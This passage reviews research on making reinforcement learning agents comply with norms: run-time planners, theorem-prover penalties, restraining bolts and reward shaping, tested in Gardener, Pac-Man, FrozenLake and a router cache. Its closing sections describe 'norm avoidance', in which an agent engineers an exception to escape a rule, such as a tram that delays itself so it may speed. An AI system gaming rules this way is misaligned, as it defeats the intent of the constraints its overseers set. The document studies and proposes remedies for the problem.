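These limits are optimistic because the published times are averages. A real-time system has to meet its deadline at every step, including steps with unusually many frogs nearby. In Gardener, a late plan does no harm because the frogs move only once per time step. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres in 179 ms and 91 metres in 6.5 seconds.

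## What the planner achieved in games and network caching

Adam and Eiter tested their planner in Gardener and Pac-Man and on a simulated network router. In each test, they compared a policy that ignores the norms with the same policy plus the planner. They used the utility-based policy fix throughout so that an agent with no strict fix would not get stuck.

The planner runs from the first move, so the tests measure how well it works as a permanent supervisor. If it started only after an actual violation, every Gardener run that used it would include at least one killing.

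Adam and Eiter expected a longer horizon k and a larger window radius r to reduce violations. They also expected that increasing one far beyond the other would work less well than increasing both.

### Plants and frogs on the large boards

For each version of Gardener, Adam and Eiter generated 80 random boards, 20 in each of four sizes from 10 by 10 to 100 by 100. Walls took up a quarter of the cells, and living things took up 5% on half of the boards and 10% on the other half. The published results cover only the 100 by 100 boards, apparently ten for each version.

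The boards with frogs hold half as many living things as those without, and a quarter as many plants, so it makes sense to compare each result with the learned policy's result on the same boards, but not with results from the other set.

The table gives the average number of plants and frogs that the agent killed per run. In the columns marked "two steps", the agent carried out two steps of each plan before planning again.

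| Setting | No frogs: plants | No frogs, two steps: plants | Frogs: plants / frogs | Frogs, two steps: plants / frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| policy alone | 11.2 | 11.2 | 4.00 / 2.80 | 4.00 / 2.80 |
| r = 3, k = 1 | 6.0 | – | 2.02 / 1.24 | – |
| r = 3, k = 2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 1.74 / 1.14 | 1.56 / 1.24 |
| r = 3, k = 4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.80 |
| r = 3, k = 6 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
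| r = 5, k = 1 | 6.0 | – | 1.90 / 1.12 | – |
| r = 5, k = 2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.80 / 0.82 | 1.70 / 1.08 |
| r = 5, k = 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.74 |
| r = 5, k = 6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.02 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.74 |

Without frogs, planning one step ahead reduced the number of plants killed from 11.2 to 6.0. The best setting, r = 5 and k = 6, reduced it to 2.7, 76% below the policy alone. With frogs, r = 3 and k = 6 reduced total killings by 78%, from 6.80 to 1.50.

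The larger window did not improve on this. With r = 5 and k = 6, the agent killed 1.02 plants and 0.66 frogs, slightly more than with r = 3, although each plan took more than four times as long to compute. This result doesn't fit the expectation that the window and the horizon should grow together.

The difference is small enough to be due to chance. With k = 1, a frog more than two cells away cannot meet the agent on the next move, so both radii should give the same result. In the tests they gave totals of 3.26 and 3.02 killings, a gap of 0.24, which is larger than the gap of 0.18 at k = 6. All the averages with frogs are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per setting. If so, the agent killed 43 plants with the small window and 51 with the large one.

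A larger window doesn't help much with frogs, possibly because the planner judges plans by their worst case. Ignoring walls, a frog anywhere in the window with r = 5 could meet the agent within six steps. When several frogs are in view, most plans therefore look dangerous, and the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

Adam and Eiter report that compliance was not significantly worse when the agent carried out two steps per plan, although this should make it less careful. In eight of the twelve settings, the agent killed slightly less. Perhaps an agent that commits to two steps of a detour is less likely to turn back to the plant it has just avoided, but some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

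Adam and Eiter do not report how often the agent reached the target in Gardener or how many steps it took. An agent that paced between two empty cells would kill no plants, so the number of plants killed cannot alone show how much the norm hindered the agent in reaching the target.

### Pac-Man with two ghosts and with four

For Pac-Man, Adam and Eiter used three mazes from the Berkeley software. Their published table covers two of them, mediumClassic with two ghosts and the larger originalClassic with four. They ran 1,000 games in each setting.

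They also used two learned policies. The "hungry" policy hunts scared ghosts, while the "simple" policy avoids all ghosts and so seldom breaks the norms. The planner improved the simple policy only marginally. The table below gives the hungry policy's results for r = 5, including the number of ghosts eaten per game. Under the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man may eat only the blue ghost.

| Maze and setting | Vegan: blue / other | Wins | Score | Vegetarian: blue / other | Wins | Score |
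|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, policy alone | 0.83 / 0.82 | 92% | 1559 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 92% | 1559 |
| medium, k = 1 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 91% | 1209 | 0.79 / 0.00 | 91% | 1362 |
| medium, k = 2 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 93% | 1236 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 90% | 1364 |
| medium, k = 4 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 95% | 1262 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 90% | 1352 |
| medium, k = 6 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 95% | 1257 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 90% | 1340 |
| original, policy alone | 0.60 / 1.68 | 81% | 2581 | 0.60 / 1.68 | 81% | 2581 |
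| original, k = 1 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 78% | 2023 | 0.55 / 0.02 | 78% | 2145 |
| original, k = 2 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 83% | 2126 | 0.52 / 0.04 | 82% | 2202 |
| original, k = 4 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 85% | 2156 | 0.52 / 0.01 | 82% | 2210 |
| original, k = 6 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 88% | 2212 | 0.54 / 0.02 | 83% | 2243 |

With k = 1, the planner already prevents nearly all violations. In the large maze under the vegan norm, the average number of ghosts eaten per game falls from 2.28 to 0.09. In the medium maze under the vegetarian norm, Pac-Man eats practically no forbidden ghosts at any horizon. Adam and Eiter call this full compliance, though the average would still round to 0.00 if Pac-Man ate as many as four forbidden ghosts in 1,000 games.

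A longer horizon mainly helps Pac-Man win more often. In the large maze under the vegan norm, he won 78% of his games with k = 1, fewer than the 81% he won with the policy alone, but 88% with k = 6. In the medium maze, wins rose from 91% to 95%. With the smaller window, wins in the large maze rose less, from 76% to 83%.

Under the vegetarian norm, the win rate rose from 78% to 83% in the large maze but did not rise in the medium one. Over 1,000 games, chance could shift a win rate by a point or two but is very unlikely to shift it by ten.

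Adam and Eiter don't explain why planning ahead helps Pac-Man win. Avoiding scared ghosts, which become dangerous again after a while, may not be the reason, because in earlier tests on the medium maze, a policy that avoided all ghosts won no more often than one that hunted them. The longer plans may help him avoid ghosts that are already dangerous, which would be useful but unrelated to norms.

### What the uneaten ghosts were worth

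The agent's score fell in every setting. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because Pac-Man forgoes 200 points for each ghost he does not eat. One can estimate how much of the loss comes from these missed points and how much from worse play.

In the medium maze, the policy alone ate 1.65 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm with k = 6, it ate 0.02. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so it lost 1.63 × 200 = 326 points per game. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a defeat, so each percentage point in the win rate is worth about 10 points per game. The next table applies the same calculation to the shortest and longest horizons, again for r = 5, with gains shown as negative numbers.

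| Maze and norm | k | Fall in score | Due to uneaten ghosts | Due to fewer wins | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, vegan | 1 | 350 | 326 | 10 | 14 |
| medium, vegan | 6 | 302 | 326 | −30 | 6 |
| medium, vegetarian | 1 | 197 | 172 | 10 | 15 |
| medium, vegetarian | 6 | 219 | 176 | 20 | 23 |
| original, vegan | 1 | 558 | 438 | 30 | 90 |
| original, vegan | 6 | 369 | 450 | −70 | −11 |
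| original, vegetarian | 1 | 436 | 342 | 30 | 64 |
| original, vegetarian | 6 | 338 | 344 | −20 | 14 |

In every case, most of the drop in score came from the ghosts Pac-Man did not eat. In three of the four cases with k = 6, the score fell by less than those ghosts were worth, because Pac-Man won more games.

The exception is the one-step check in the large maze, where Pac-Man lost about 100 points per game beyond the value of the ghosts. Some of this comes from lost games. The rest probably comes from detours, which subtract a point per step, and from food he had not eaten when he died. A longer horizon removed nearly all of this extra loss.

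### Two norms for a router's cache

The third experiment uses a content-centric network instead of a grid. In such a network, users request data by name, without specifying which machine has it, so a router that has kept a copy can answer the request itself. This is called a cache hit. The router needs a policy for what to discard when its cache is full. A common one is LRU ("least recently used"), which discards the item that has gone unused the longest.

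LRU is a fixed rule with no training. Adam and Eiter assume that a higher-level policy has selected it from several standard caching policies, as some learned systems do. The experiment therefore shows that the planner can work with a policy that isn't learned, but it doesn't test a learned caching policy.

They simulated a network of five consumers, five routers and three content providers for 30 seconds. The content consisted of movies, news and government information. They observed one router with space for 18 packages, which was a bottleneck for all the traffic, and gave it two norms:

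- Do not keep news, which has low priority, for more than 10 time steps.
- Do not remove government content, which has high priority, before it is 20 time steps old.

The planner planned three steps ahead, with penalties that depended on the age of the content. The five scenarios differed in what the consumers requested and how often.

| Scenario | Packages | Low-priority violations: LRU / with planner | High-priority violations: LRU / with planner | Cache hits: LRU / with planner |
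|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 504 / 52 | 20 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 | 358 | 1419 / 76 | 20 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| 3 | 289 | 271 / 52 | 95 / 88 | 7 / 8 |
| 4 | 389 | 744 / 62 | 53 / 0 | 4 / 5 |
| 5 | 419 | 2352 / 128 | 99 / 0 | 10 / 7 |

Across all five scenarios, low-priority violations fell 93%, from 5,290 to 370. High-priority violations disappeared in four scenarios and barely changed in the fifth.

The software probably counts the two kinds of violation differently. In scenario 5, LRU commits 2,352 low-priority violations with only 419 packages, so the count must include every time step for which an item stays too long, or something similar. Each early removal of a government package is only one violation.

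In scenario 3, 88 high-priority violations remain. Adam and Eiter explain that violations are unavoidable because consumers request so much government content that it fills the cache. The cache holds 18 packages, and each government package must stay for 20 steps. If more than 18 government packages arrive within 20 steps, the router has to remove one too early. This assumes that the router must store every package that arrives. Otherwise, it could turn some away without breaking the norm.

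Some violations were therefore unavoidable, but all 88 may not have been. Suppose one government package arrives at every step. If the router always removes the oldest, each package leaves after about 18 steps, so every removal is a violation, but only about two steps short of the required 20. If it instead removes about one package in ten right after it arrives, the others can stay for the full 20 steps. The second approach causes far fewer violations, but each is more serious. If the planner's penalties are lower for packages that have almost reached the required age, it would choose the first approach. Counting violations would then miss an improvement in how serious they are.

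The effect on cache performance is hard to judge because there were so few hits. In total, LRU had 25 hits with 1,840 packages and the planner had 24. Adam and Eiter note that performance decreased in only one scenario, where hits fell from 10 to 7, but differences this small mean little. A cache with so few hits is also a poor test of how much the norms reduce performance. Adam and Eiter leave a more extensive study to future work.

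### How much a one-step check achieves

With k = 1 and r above 2, the planner is effectively the normative supervisor. In the medium maze under the vegan norm, its wins and average score were nearly the same as the supervisor's, and the one-step filter by Hatschka and colleagues had similar results.

One can therefore treat the result at k = 1 as what any reasonable filter would contribute, and the difference between k = 1 and k = 6 as what lookahead adds. The table gives violations per run or game, using the same window for both horizons.

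| Test | Policy alone | k = 1 | k = 6 | Share of the reduction already reached at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener, no frogs, r = 5 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 61% |
| Gardener, frogs, r = 3 | 6.80 | 3.26 | 1.50 | 67% |
| Pac-Man, medium, vegan, r = 3 | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Pac-Man, original, vegan, r = 5 | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Pac-Man, original, vegetarian, r = 5 | 1.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100% |

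In Pac-Man, almost all of the improvement comes from checking the next move, because ghosts are scared only for short periods and Pac-Man can usually turn away from one at the last moment. In Gardener, about a third of the improvement depends on looking further ahead.

Lookahead seems more important if we count only the violations that the one-step check leaves. In the first four rows, setting k = 6 removes between 54% and 67% of them. In the large maze under the vegan norm, the agent eats about 30 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 90. An operator who regards each violation as serious might well accept the longer computation.

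Adam and Eiter tested the router only with k = 3, so their results don't show whether lookahead helped. The two norms are also close to ordinary caching rules. A programmer could write a few lines of code to make LRU discard expired news first and recent government content last, without a planner. That version might perform just as well.

### Penalties set by hand

The results also depend on the penalties and rewards that Adam and Eiter chose. In Gardener, the penalty for killing a living thing is larger than the reward for any single action, but a plan's score also includes terms that discourage loops and reward reaching the target. Adam and Eiter did not publish tests with any of these terms removed.

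On the boards without frogs, one step of lookahead is enough to spare almost every plant if the norm has strict priority, yet the agent killed six plants per run with k = 1. The terms that discourage walking in circles must sometimes have outweighed the penalty for killing a plant.

With k = 1, the agent hesitates in front of a plant until the other terms push it forward. A longer horizon lets it find the detour before that happens, which accounts for the improvement from 6.0 to 2.7. With a higher penalty for killing, the figure for k = 1 might be close to zero, but more agents might get stuck. Without knowing how many agents reached the target, one can't tell whether the chosen weights strike a good balance.

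The weights probably matter less in Pac-Man. A violation outweighs the rewards there too, but one-step filters that rank violations quite differently got almost the same results.

### Policies learned by neural networks

In Adam and Eiter's tests, the planner did not correct any policy learned by a neural network. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) later applied policy fixes to such policies in *OFTEN-DEEPRL* and also developed a method that uses the planner during training. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler reproduce their results for a small Pac-Man maze of 5 by 18 cells with two ghosts.

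With policy fixes, Pac-Man won 88% of his games under the vegan norm and ate 0.19 ghosts per game. Under the vegetarian norm, he won only 74% and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game. Without norms, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's own networks ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The planner therefore seems to work with neural networks too, but it left more vegan violations than in the larger mazes, and the low win rate under the vegetarian norm is a concern.

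Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents with penalties for violations, and these agents did better than the planner under the vegan norm, eating fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game. This is evidence against the planner as a permanent solution, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Neufeld and colleagues used more training than Lopez-Miguel and colleagues and took the planner's figures from the earlier publication instead of running it on their own networks.

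### What a fair comparison would need

For Gardener without frogs, the most obvious method to compare against is an ordinary route planner, because nothing on the board moves and the map is known. A standard shortest-path algorithm could give each plant a very high weight and find the route with the fewest killings. On 10,000 cells, this takes a fraction of a second and runs only once, whereas Adam and Eiter's planner runs again at every step. The result would also show how many of the remaining 2.7 killings were avoidable.

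For games with moving frogs and ghosts, a shield would be a better baseline, at least on boards small enough to compute one. Comparing the planner with a shield would show how much protection the agent loses by looking only six steps ahead. The test would also have to include positions with no safe action, where a shield can't help.

Because the planner is meant as an interim solution, a comparison with a retrained policy should count the violations that the agent commits under the old policy during retraining. Retraining may be the worse choice if the agent has to work without any norms for a day, even if it eats almost no ghosts afterward.

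To isolate the effect of lookahead, one would run the planner with several horizons while keeping the weights fixed, then repeat this with other weights. It would also help to run the planner without the norms. If Pac-Man still won more games with k = 6 than with the policy alone, the gain would come from planning in general. Each test should report how often the agent reached its goal and how much results varied between runs. Adam and Eiter write that violations varied much less with the planner than without it, but give no figures for this.

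All the published tests of the planner also give it a correct description of how the environment works. In Gardener, for example, the program specifies that a frog moves one cell at a time. If some frogs could jump two cells, a plan that passed every check could still end in a killing. Errors in the description are likely to matter more in driving than in a maze game. Testing the planner with frogs that occasionally break the one-cell rule would show how quickly its advantage disappears when the description is wrong.

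## Building norms into training instead

A planner that corrects a finished policy can't look beyond its planning horizon, and the policy never learns that the planner will intervene. An agent that learns the norms during training has neither problem. If a turn tends to lead to a violation twenty steps later, the penalty gradually lowers the Q-values of the earlier moves as well, and the agent learns to take another route. The disadvantage is that the norms become part of the policy, so a new norm requires more training, and the amount depends on the method.

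### One policy for points, another for the norm

The 2018 work on policy orchestration, by Noothigattu and colleagues, kept the two aims apart. One policy learned to score points in Pac-Man. Another learned from demonstrations in which the player avoided eating ghosts: the method inferred a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and trained a policy on it. A third component, a contextual bandit, then learned which of the two policies should choose the next move in the current state. (A bandit is a simple learning algorithm that chooses among a few options and keeps track of how well each one pays.)

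An observer can therefore tell at every step whether the agent is pursuing points or following the norm. However, Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that each of the two policies remains opaque, and that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the demonstrations are ethical. Neufeld also reports that the normative supervisor was as effective as orchestration and could handle many more kinds of norms.

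Because the norm isn't written down anywhere, even a small exception, such as allowing Pac-Man to eat orange ghosts, means that someone has to collect new demonstrations, train a new norm policy and retrain the bandit. Only the policy for points can be reused.

### Punishments from a theorem prover

The normative supervisor can also work during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the agent may take any action, and the supervisor uses its theorem prover to check whether the norms forbid that action. If they do, the agent receives a punishment. The paper calls this method norm-guided reinforcement learning.

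The agent learns two Q-functions, one for the points and one for the punishments, and there are two ways to combine them. The first is a weighted sum. The second, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, compares the actions by

min(Q_norm(s, a), C)

where C is a threshold, and uses the Q-values for points only to break ties. Suppose that the expected punishments are −0.9 for going north, −0.2 for east and 0 for south. With C = 0, only south remains. With C = −0.5, east and south both count as −0.5, so the agent chooses between them by points. The threshold thus sets how much risk of a violation the agent may ignore.

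In a small version of Pac-Man, both ways of combining the Q-functions produced the same optimal policy, and the size of the punishment made no difference. The size is expected not to matter in the lexicographic version when C = 0, since doubling every punishment doesn't change their order.

A punishment that depends only on whether an action is forbidden can't rank two forbidden actions. This matters for contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the merchant's duty to negotiate if he has entered an area with bandits. If every available action is forbidden, they all receive the same punishment and the merchant chooses by profit. Neufeld therefore replaced the yes-or-no check with *violation counting*, in which the punishment grows with the number of norms an action breaks. Because the agent adds up punishments over time, it can also learn to accept one violation now to avoid two later, which the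 run-time supervisor can't do.

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow. Neufeld therefore uses an algorithm to construct a "normative filter", a function that replaces the repeated calls to the prover and makes training much faster.

When a norm changes, the operator edits the rules, and the supervisor derives the new punishments from them. Nobody has to redesign the reward function by hand, but the agent still has to retrain. Until it has, the supervisor can use the same edited rules to filter the old policy's actions.

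### Restraining bolts

A check on one state and one action can't express a norm such as "visit the market before sunset". In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write such norms in linear temporal logic, interpreted over finite runs. They adapt the restraining bolt, a technique by De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

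A restraining bolt turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as events happen. One state might mean "has left home but not yet reached the market". The agent treats the automaton's state as part of the environment's state, so ordinary Q-learning can account for what has happened so far. In the original technique, the agent receives an extra reward whenever the automaton is in a state that means compliance.

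With conditional norms, these rewards can backfire. Take a merchant who starts among bandits and passes a rock and a tree on the way to the market. He gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one he sells. A norm forbids him to extract wood from trees. He complies with it whenever he is not at a tree, so he collects the reward r at nearly every step. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

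- He takes only the ore and sells it.
- He takes both ore and wood, and loses r once.
- He stays with the bandits and keeps trying to escape, which gives him r for five more steps and costs him 50 points at the end.

With a typical discount of γ = 0.9, the first policy beats the second only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is about 103. It beats the third only if r is below about 60. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so the merchant either takes the wood or never goes to market. Neufeld and colleagues observed agents getting stuck like this in their experiments.

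Their *normative restraining bolts* penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. For an obligation to do α whenever β holds, the automaton watches for

♦(β ∧ ¬α)

which means that at some point β holds and α doesn't. A merchant who stands around among bandits now gains nothing by it. After each violation, the automaton resets. Without the reset, the merchant would go on paying after his first violation whatever he did, and would have no reason to avoid the next one. To represent an exception, Neufeld and colleagues add a reward that cancels the penalty.

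They tested three sets of norms, with 5,000 training episodes for each:

| Norms | Penalties and rewards | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked there, hand over the goods | −5 and −120 | He hands over his goods in the unavoidable area and avoids the second one |
| Take no wood, unless you have none | −100, and +100 for the exception | He takes wood exactly once |
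| Reach the market before sunset | −50 | He takes a shorter, less profitable route |

These numbers came from trial and error, so they may not suit another map. Adding a norm adds an automaton, which multiplies the number of states. The old Q-table has no entries for the new combinations. Changing only a penalty keeps the states but makes the old Q-values wrong. In both cases the agent must be retrained. Neufeld and colleagues expected multi-objective learning to make norms easier to revise and to let an algorithm compute the smallest sufficient penalties. A paper that combines restraining bolts with multi-objective learning won a distinguished-paper award at IJCAI 2025, a major AI conference.

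### A slippery lake with a moving obstacle

One can also use a planner during training and let the agent act without it afterwards. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, studied this in FrozenLake, a standard practice environment in which the agent crosses a grid representing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its average return is the share of runs in which it reaches the goal.

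In the original game, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Schmitt raised this to 80%, with a 10% chance of slipping to either side, and added three things to the lake:

- The *traverser* follows a fixed path across the ice. It may share a tile with the agent and does no harm by itself.
- A *cracked tile* breaks if the agent and the traverser are on it together, which ends the run.
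- *Presents* earn no reward in the game, but the planner gives the agent a reason to collect them.

Two of the norms have contrary-to-duty obligations. The agent must not enter the traverser's tile, but if it does, it must keep moving in the same direction. It must also stay on safe tiles, those that don't border a hole, and if it leaves them, it must return at once. Other norms concern reaching the goal, moving towards it, and taking or leaving the presents. Each norm has a priority level, as a weak constraint does.

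Schmitt's planner uses telingo and assumes that every move succeeds and that the traverser stays where it is. Schmitt made both assumptions deliberately, to find out whether learning would make up for them. The planner sometimes overrides the Q-table during training, but the trained policy acts without the planner in the final tests.

The table shows how often the agent reached the goal on six boards, averaged over 100 trained policies with 100 test runs each. The only norm in these experiments was the duty to reach the goal.

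| Board | No planner | Planner at random moments | Planner in new states | Planner at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, A | 17% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| 6 × 4, A | 1% | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| 6 × 4, B | 1% | 9% | 32% | 32% |
| 7 × 4, A | 20% | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| 7 × 4, C | 25% | 41% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 × 8, A | 20% | 58% | 54% | 54% |

Without a planner, the agent has to reach the goal by accident before it can learn, and on most boards this happens too rarely. The planner helps mainly by guiding the agent to the goal. Simpler hints sometimes work nearly as well. On the 4 × 4 board, an agent without a planner reached the goal in 59% of its runs when its Q-table initially favoured moves towards the goal.

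Planning also has to continue for long enough. When Schmitt made planning less frequent as training went on, results on board 6 × 4 A improved and then declined, ending at 37%.

### What the planner did not know

The exception in the table is board 7 × 4 C, where the agent did worse with constant planning than with no planning. The traverser moves along the top row from right to left, the agent's shortest path runs from left to right, and they meet in the middle on a cracked tile. One extra step beforehand would avoid the accident, but the planner treats the traverser as stationary and keeps sending the agent along the shortest path. Agents that planned only at random moments had more chances to find the extra step and did much better.

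On board 6 × 4 B, the planner first sent the agent right, towards the cracked tiles. The traverser then moved onto one of them, and the new plan sent the agent back left and down a longer path. Each plan was the best under the model, but taking only the first step of each did not produce the best sequence of steps. All the trained policies learned the useless first step to the right.

The planner didn't account for slipping, so it chose the shortest path even along the edge of a hole. Adding the norm to stay on safe tiles corrected this. On one 4 × 4 board, the agent reached the goal in 85% of runs with this norm and its contrary-to-duty obligation, compared with 61% without them. On an 8 × 8 board, success rose from 29% to 80%. Here the norm helped the agent reach the goal because the planner's model left out slipping.

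The norm against entering the traverser's tile didn't fill the other gap as well. On board 6 × 4 B, Schmitt's agent retreated whenever the traverser stood in its way. Its success rate fell from 32% to 13%, and it still entered the traverser's tile 0.11 times per run, as often as before. On board 7 × 4 C, the norm worked better when combined with a norm about moving towards the goal. The agent entered the traverser's tile 0.02 times per run instead of 0.64, and its success rate rose from 16% to 23%, still below the 25% that an agent without a planner achieved.

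An incomplete model is a greater risk for run-time correction than for training. Schmitt's agent could at least learn from its falls during training, whereas a run-time planner would lead the agent onto the same cracked tile every time. Checking a plan against every possible move, as Adam and Eiter's planner does, would not help much on the lake. Because the traverser may jump to distant tiles, the planner would have to treat nearly every cracked tile as dangerous at every step, and the agent might never cross. Schmitt suggests, as a compromise, that the planner predict the traverser's next move, for instance by assuming that it repeats its last one.

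### Priorities among the norms

On the 8 × 8 board with three presents, raising the duty to collect presents by one priority level changed the agent's route. When that duty had the same priority as the duty to stay on safe tiles, the agent took a path along the edges with one present on it and reached the goal in 83% of runs. When it was one level higher, the agent took a path with two presents on it, and its success rate fell to 60%.

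When several norms share a level, the planner minimises only their total number of violations. Schmitt found that it may then give up one norm completely to satisfy another, instead of balancing the two. When the norms covered only safe tiles and left out the duty to reach the goal, an agent with the planner active at every step circled within a safe area and reached the goal in 31% of runs. This resembles the Gardener agent that paces up and down in front of a plant.

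### Overruling the trained agent or changing its rewards

Schmitt also applied norms to already trained agents in three ways. *Guardrailing* removes the actions that would cause the most violations at the next step, much like the normative supervisor. *Policy fixing* looks a few steps ahead in the model by following the Q-table and, if it finds a violation, replaces the next action with the first action of a new plan. *Reward shaping* changes the rewards from which the agent learns. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal before and after each change.

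| Method | 7 × 4, contrary-to-duty norms | 8 × 8, contrary-to-duty norms | 8 × 8, all norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailing | 51% → 11% | 55% → 54% | 54% → 53% |
| Policy fixing | 52% → 9% | 54% → 24% | 54% → 47% |
| Reward shaping with penalties | 50% → 55% | 54% → 74% | 56% → 74% |

On the 7 × 4 board, Schmitt also enforced the duty to reach the goal. Guardrailing and policy fixing both disrupted routes the agent had already learned there. In a related experiment on the same board, guardrailing made the agent stall before the stretch where it would meet the traverser.

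Policy fixing did worst when it enforced only the contrary-to-duty norms. On the 8 × 8 board, the agent then left the safe tiles 2.33 times per run, up from 0.68, because the planner had a duty to return to safety but no penalty for leaving it. With all the norms enforced, the agent left the safe tiles 0.71 times per run, about as often as before. An operator who enforces a contrary-to-duty norm at run time should therefore also enforce the primary norm.

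These results are weak evidence against Adam and Eiter's version of policy fixing, because Schmitt's planner relied on the same incomplete model as during training. But they show what can happen when an incomplete model overrides a policy that has learned from the real environment.

Reward shaping gave the best results on the 8 × 8 board. With all the norms in force, the agent entered the traverser's tile 0.22 times per run instead of 0.40. Shaping was the only one of the three methods to reduce these violations. Because of the cracked tiles, avoiding the traverser also helped the agent reach the goal. Shaping affects behaviour only through learning, so these figures presumably include further training with the new rewards.

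Schmitt tried two kinds of shaping. The first assigns each state a number Φ(s), which is higher the better the state complies with the norms, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. This formula leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the agent cannot learn something useless. But that is also a weakness. If the best policy for the original reward breaks a norm, it remains the best policy after shaping, so the formula can speed up learning but can't make the agent give up reward for the sake of a norm. Nor can it represent contrary-to-duty norms, which depend on earlier states and actions. The second kind, used in the table, subtracts penalties based on the whole history of the run. It can represent such norms but has no guarantee about the optimal policy.

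In all of these experiments, the norms are in separate files that an operator can replace. With guardrailing and policy fixing, replacing a file is enough to enforce a new norm, but an agent that learned a norm through the planner or shaped rewards has to train again.

### Complying by making the norm inapplicable

An agent that learns to avoid violations may also learn to exploit the exceptions. Alcaraz (2026) calls this *norm avoidance* in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, and noticed it while testing π-NoCCHIO, which the thesis develops as a successor to the supervisor-guided method. In π-NoCCHIO, the arguments of several stakeholders determine whether a norm applies in a given situation. If a stakeholder revised an argument, an agent trained on the earlier judgements would have to relearn.

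For example, some people attributed the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns to the exception for walking a dog. Similarly, suppose Pac-Man is forbidden to eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. Eating ghosts earns points, so he has a reason to walk up to orange ones.

Alcaraz describes the problem with three functions. C is −1 if the agent does something contrary to the norm, and D is −1 if an exception has *defeated* the norm, meaning that the norm no longer applies. Both are 0 otherwise. A violation is then

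V = min(0, C − D)

Now take a tram that must obey a speed limit unless it is late. It can earn more by waiting for extra passengers and then speeding to make up the time:

| Behaviour | C | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves on time, keeps to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves on time, speeds | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| waits until it is late, then speeds | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first and third rows are equally good for an agent that minimises violations, so it picks the third for the extra passengers.

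Acting under an exception isn't always avoidance. Alcaraz's definition describes two legitimate situations. In one, an outside cause defeated the norm and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. In the other, the agent defeated the norm while compliantly pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise. As printed, the definition counts a step as avoidance if at least one of these situations doesn't apply. That can't be the intention, because the two can't both apply when the first requires an outside cause to defeat the norm and the second requires the agent to defeat it. Alcaraz's test cases fit the reading that either situation is a sufficient excuse.

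### Three remedies and six test cases

To detect avoidance, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made the norm less likely to be defeated. The agent learns this from a separate Q-function for D and remembers its responsibility for the rest of the run.

The simplest remedy, Lex, ranks actions by three criteria in strict order: fewest violations, then least non-compliance with norms the agent itself defeated, then reward. For the tram, leaving on time and waiting until it is late tie on the first criterion, but leaving on time ranks higher on the second.

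Lex is not enough when the exception has an outside cause. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road, so a car may drive on the pavement, although a longer legal route exists. Lex lets the car take the pavement because the car is not responsible for the obstacle. A second method, Lex-C, ranks two more criteria above reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying even with defeated norms. The car then takes the longer route.

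The third method, Lex-O, allows for other goals. In Alcaraz's example, a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The household gives some of its energy to its neighbours, which is a goal in its own right, and thereby qualifies to buy more. Lex-O permits this purchase, which Lex-C would block.

Alcaraz compared these methods with an agent that maximises reward alone, using one tiny environment for each of six combinations of circumstances:

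| Method | Cases with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | 6 of 6 |

Lex-C and Lex-O differ in the household case, and which is right depends on a moral judgement. Alcaraz thinks the household should reach both goals, but says those who disagree can use Lex-C, which by their judgement handles every case correctly. All six environments are deterministic and have only a few states, so the tests don't show whether an agent could learn so many Q-functions in a larger, uncertain environment. The methods also don't cover agents that cooperate by defeating each other's norms.

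### Could a run-time planner do the same?

A planner that minimises violations can avoid norms in the same way, and it doesn't need any training to do so. Imagine a Gardener board on which the agent may step on a flower bed only if it is carrying a watering can. The bed lies across the short route:

| Plan | Steps to the target | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| straight across the bed | 4 | 1 |
| fetch the can, then cross the bed | 6 | 0 |
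| walk around the bed | 10 | 0 |

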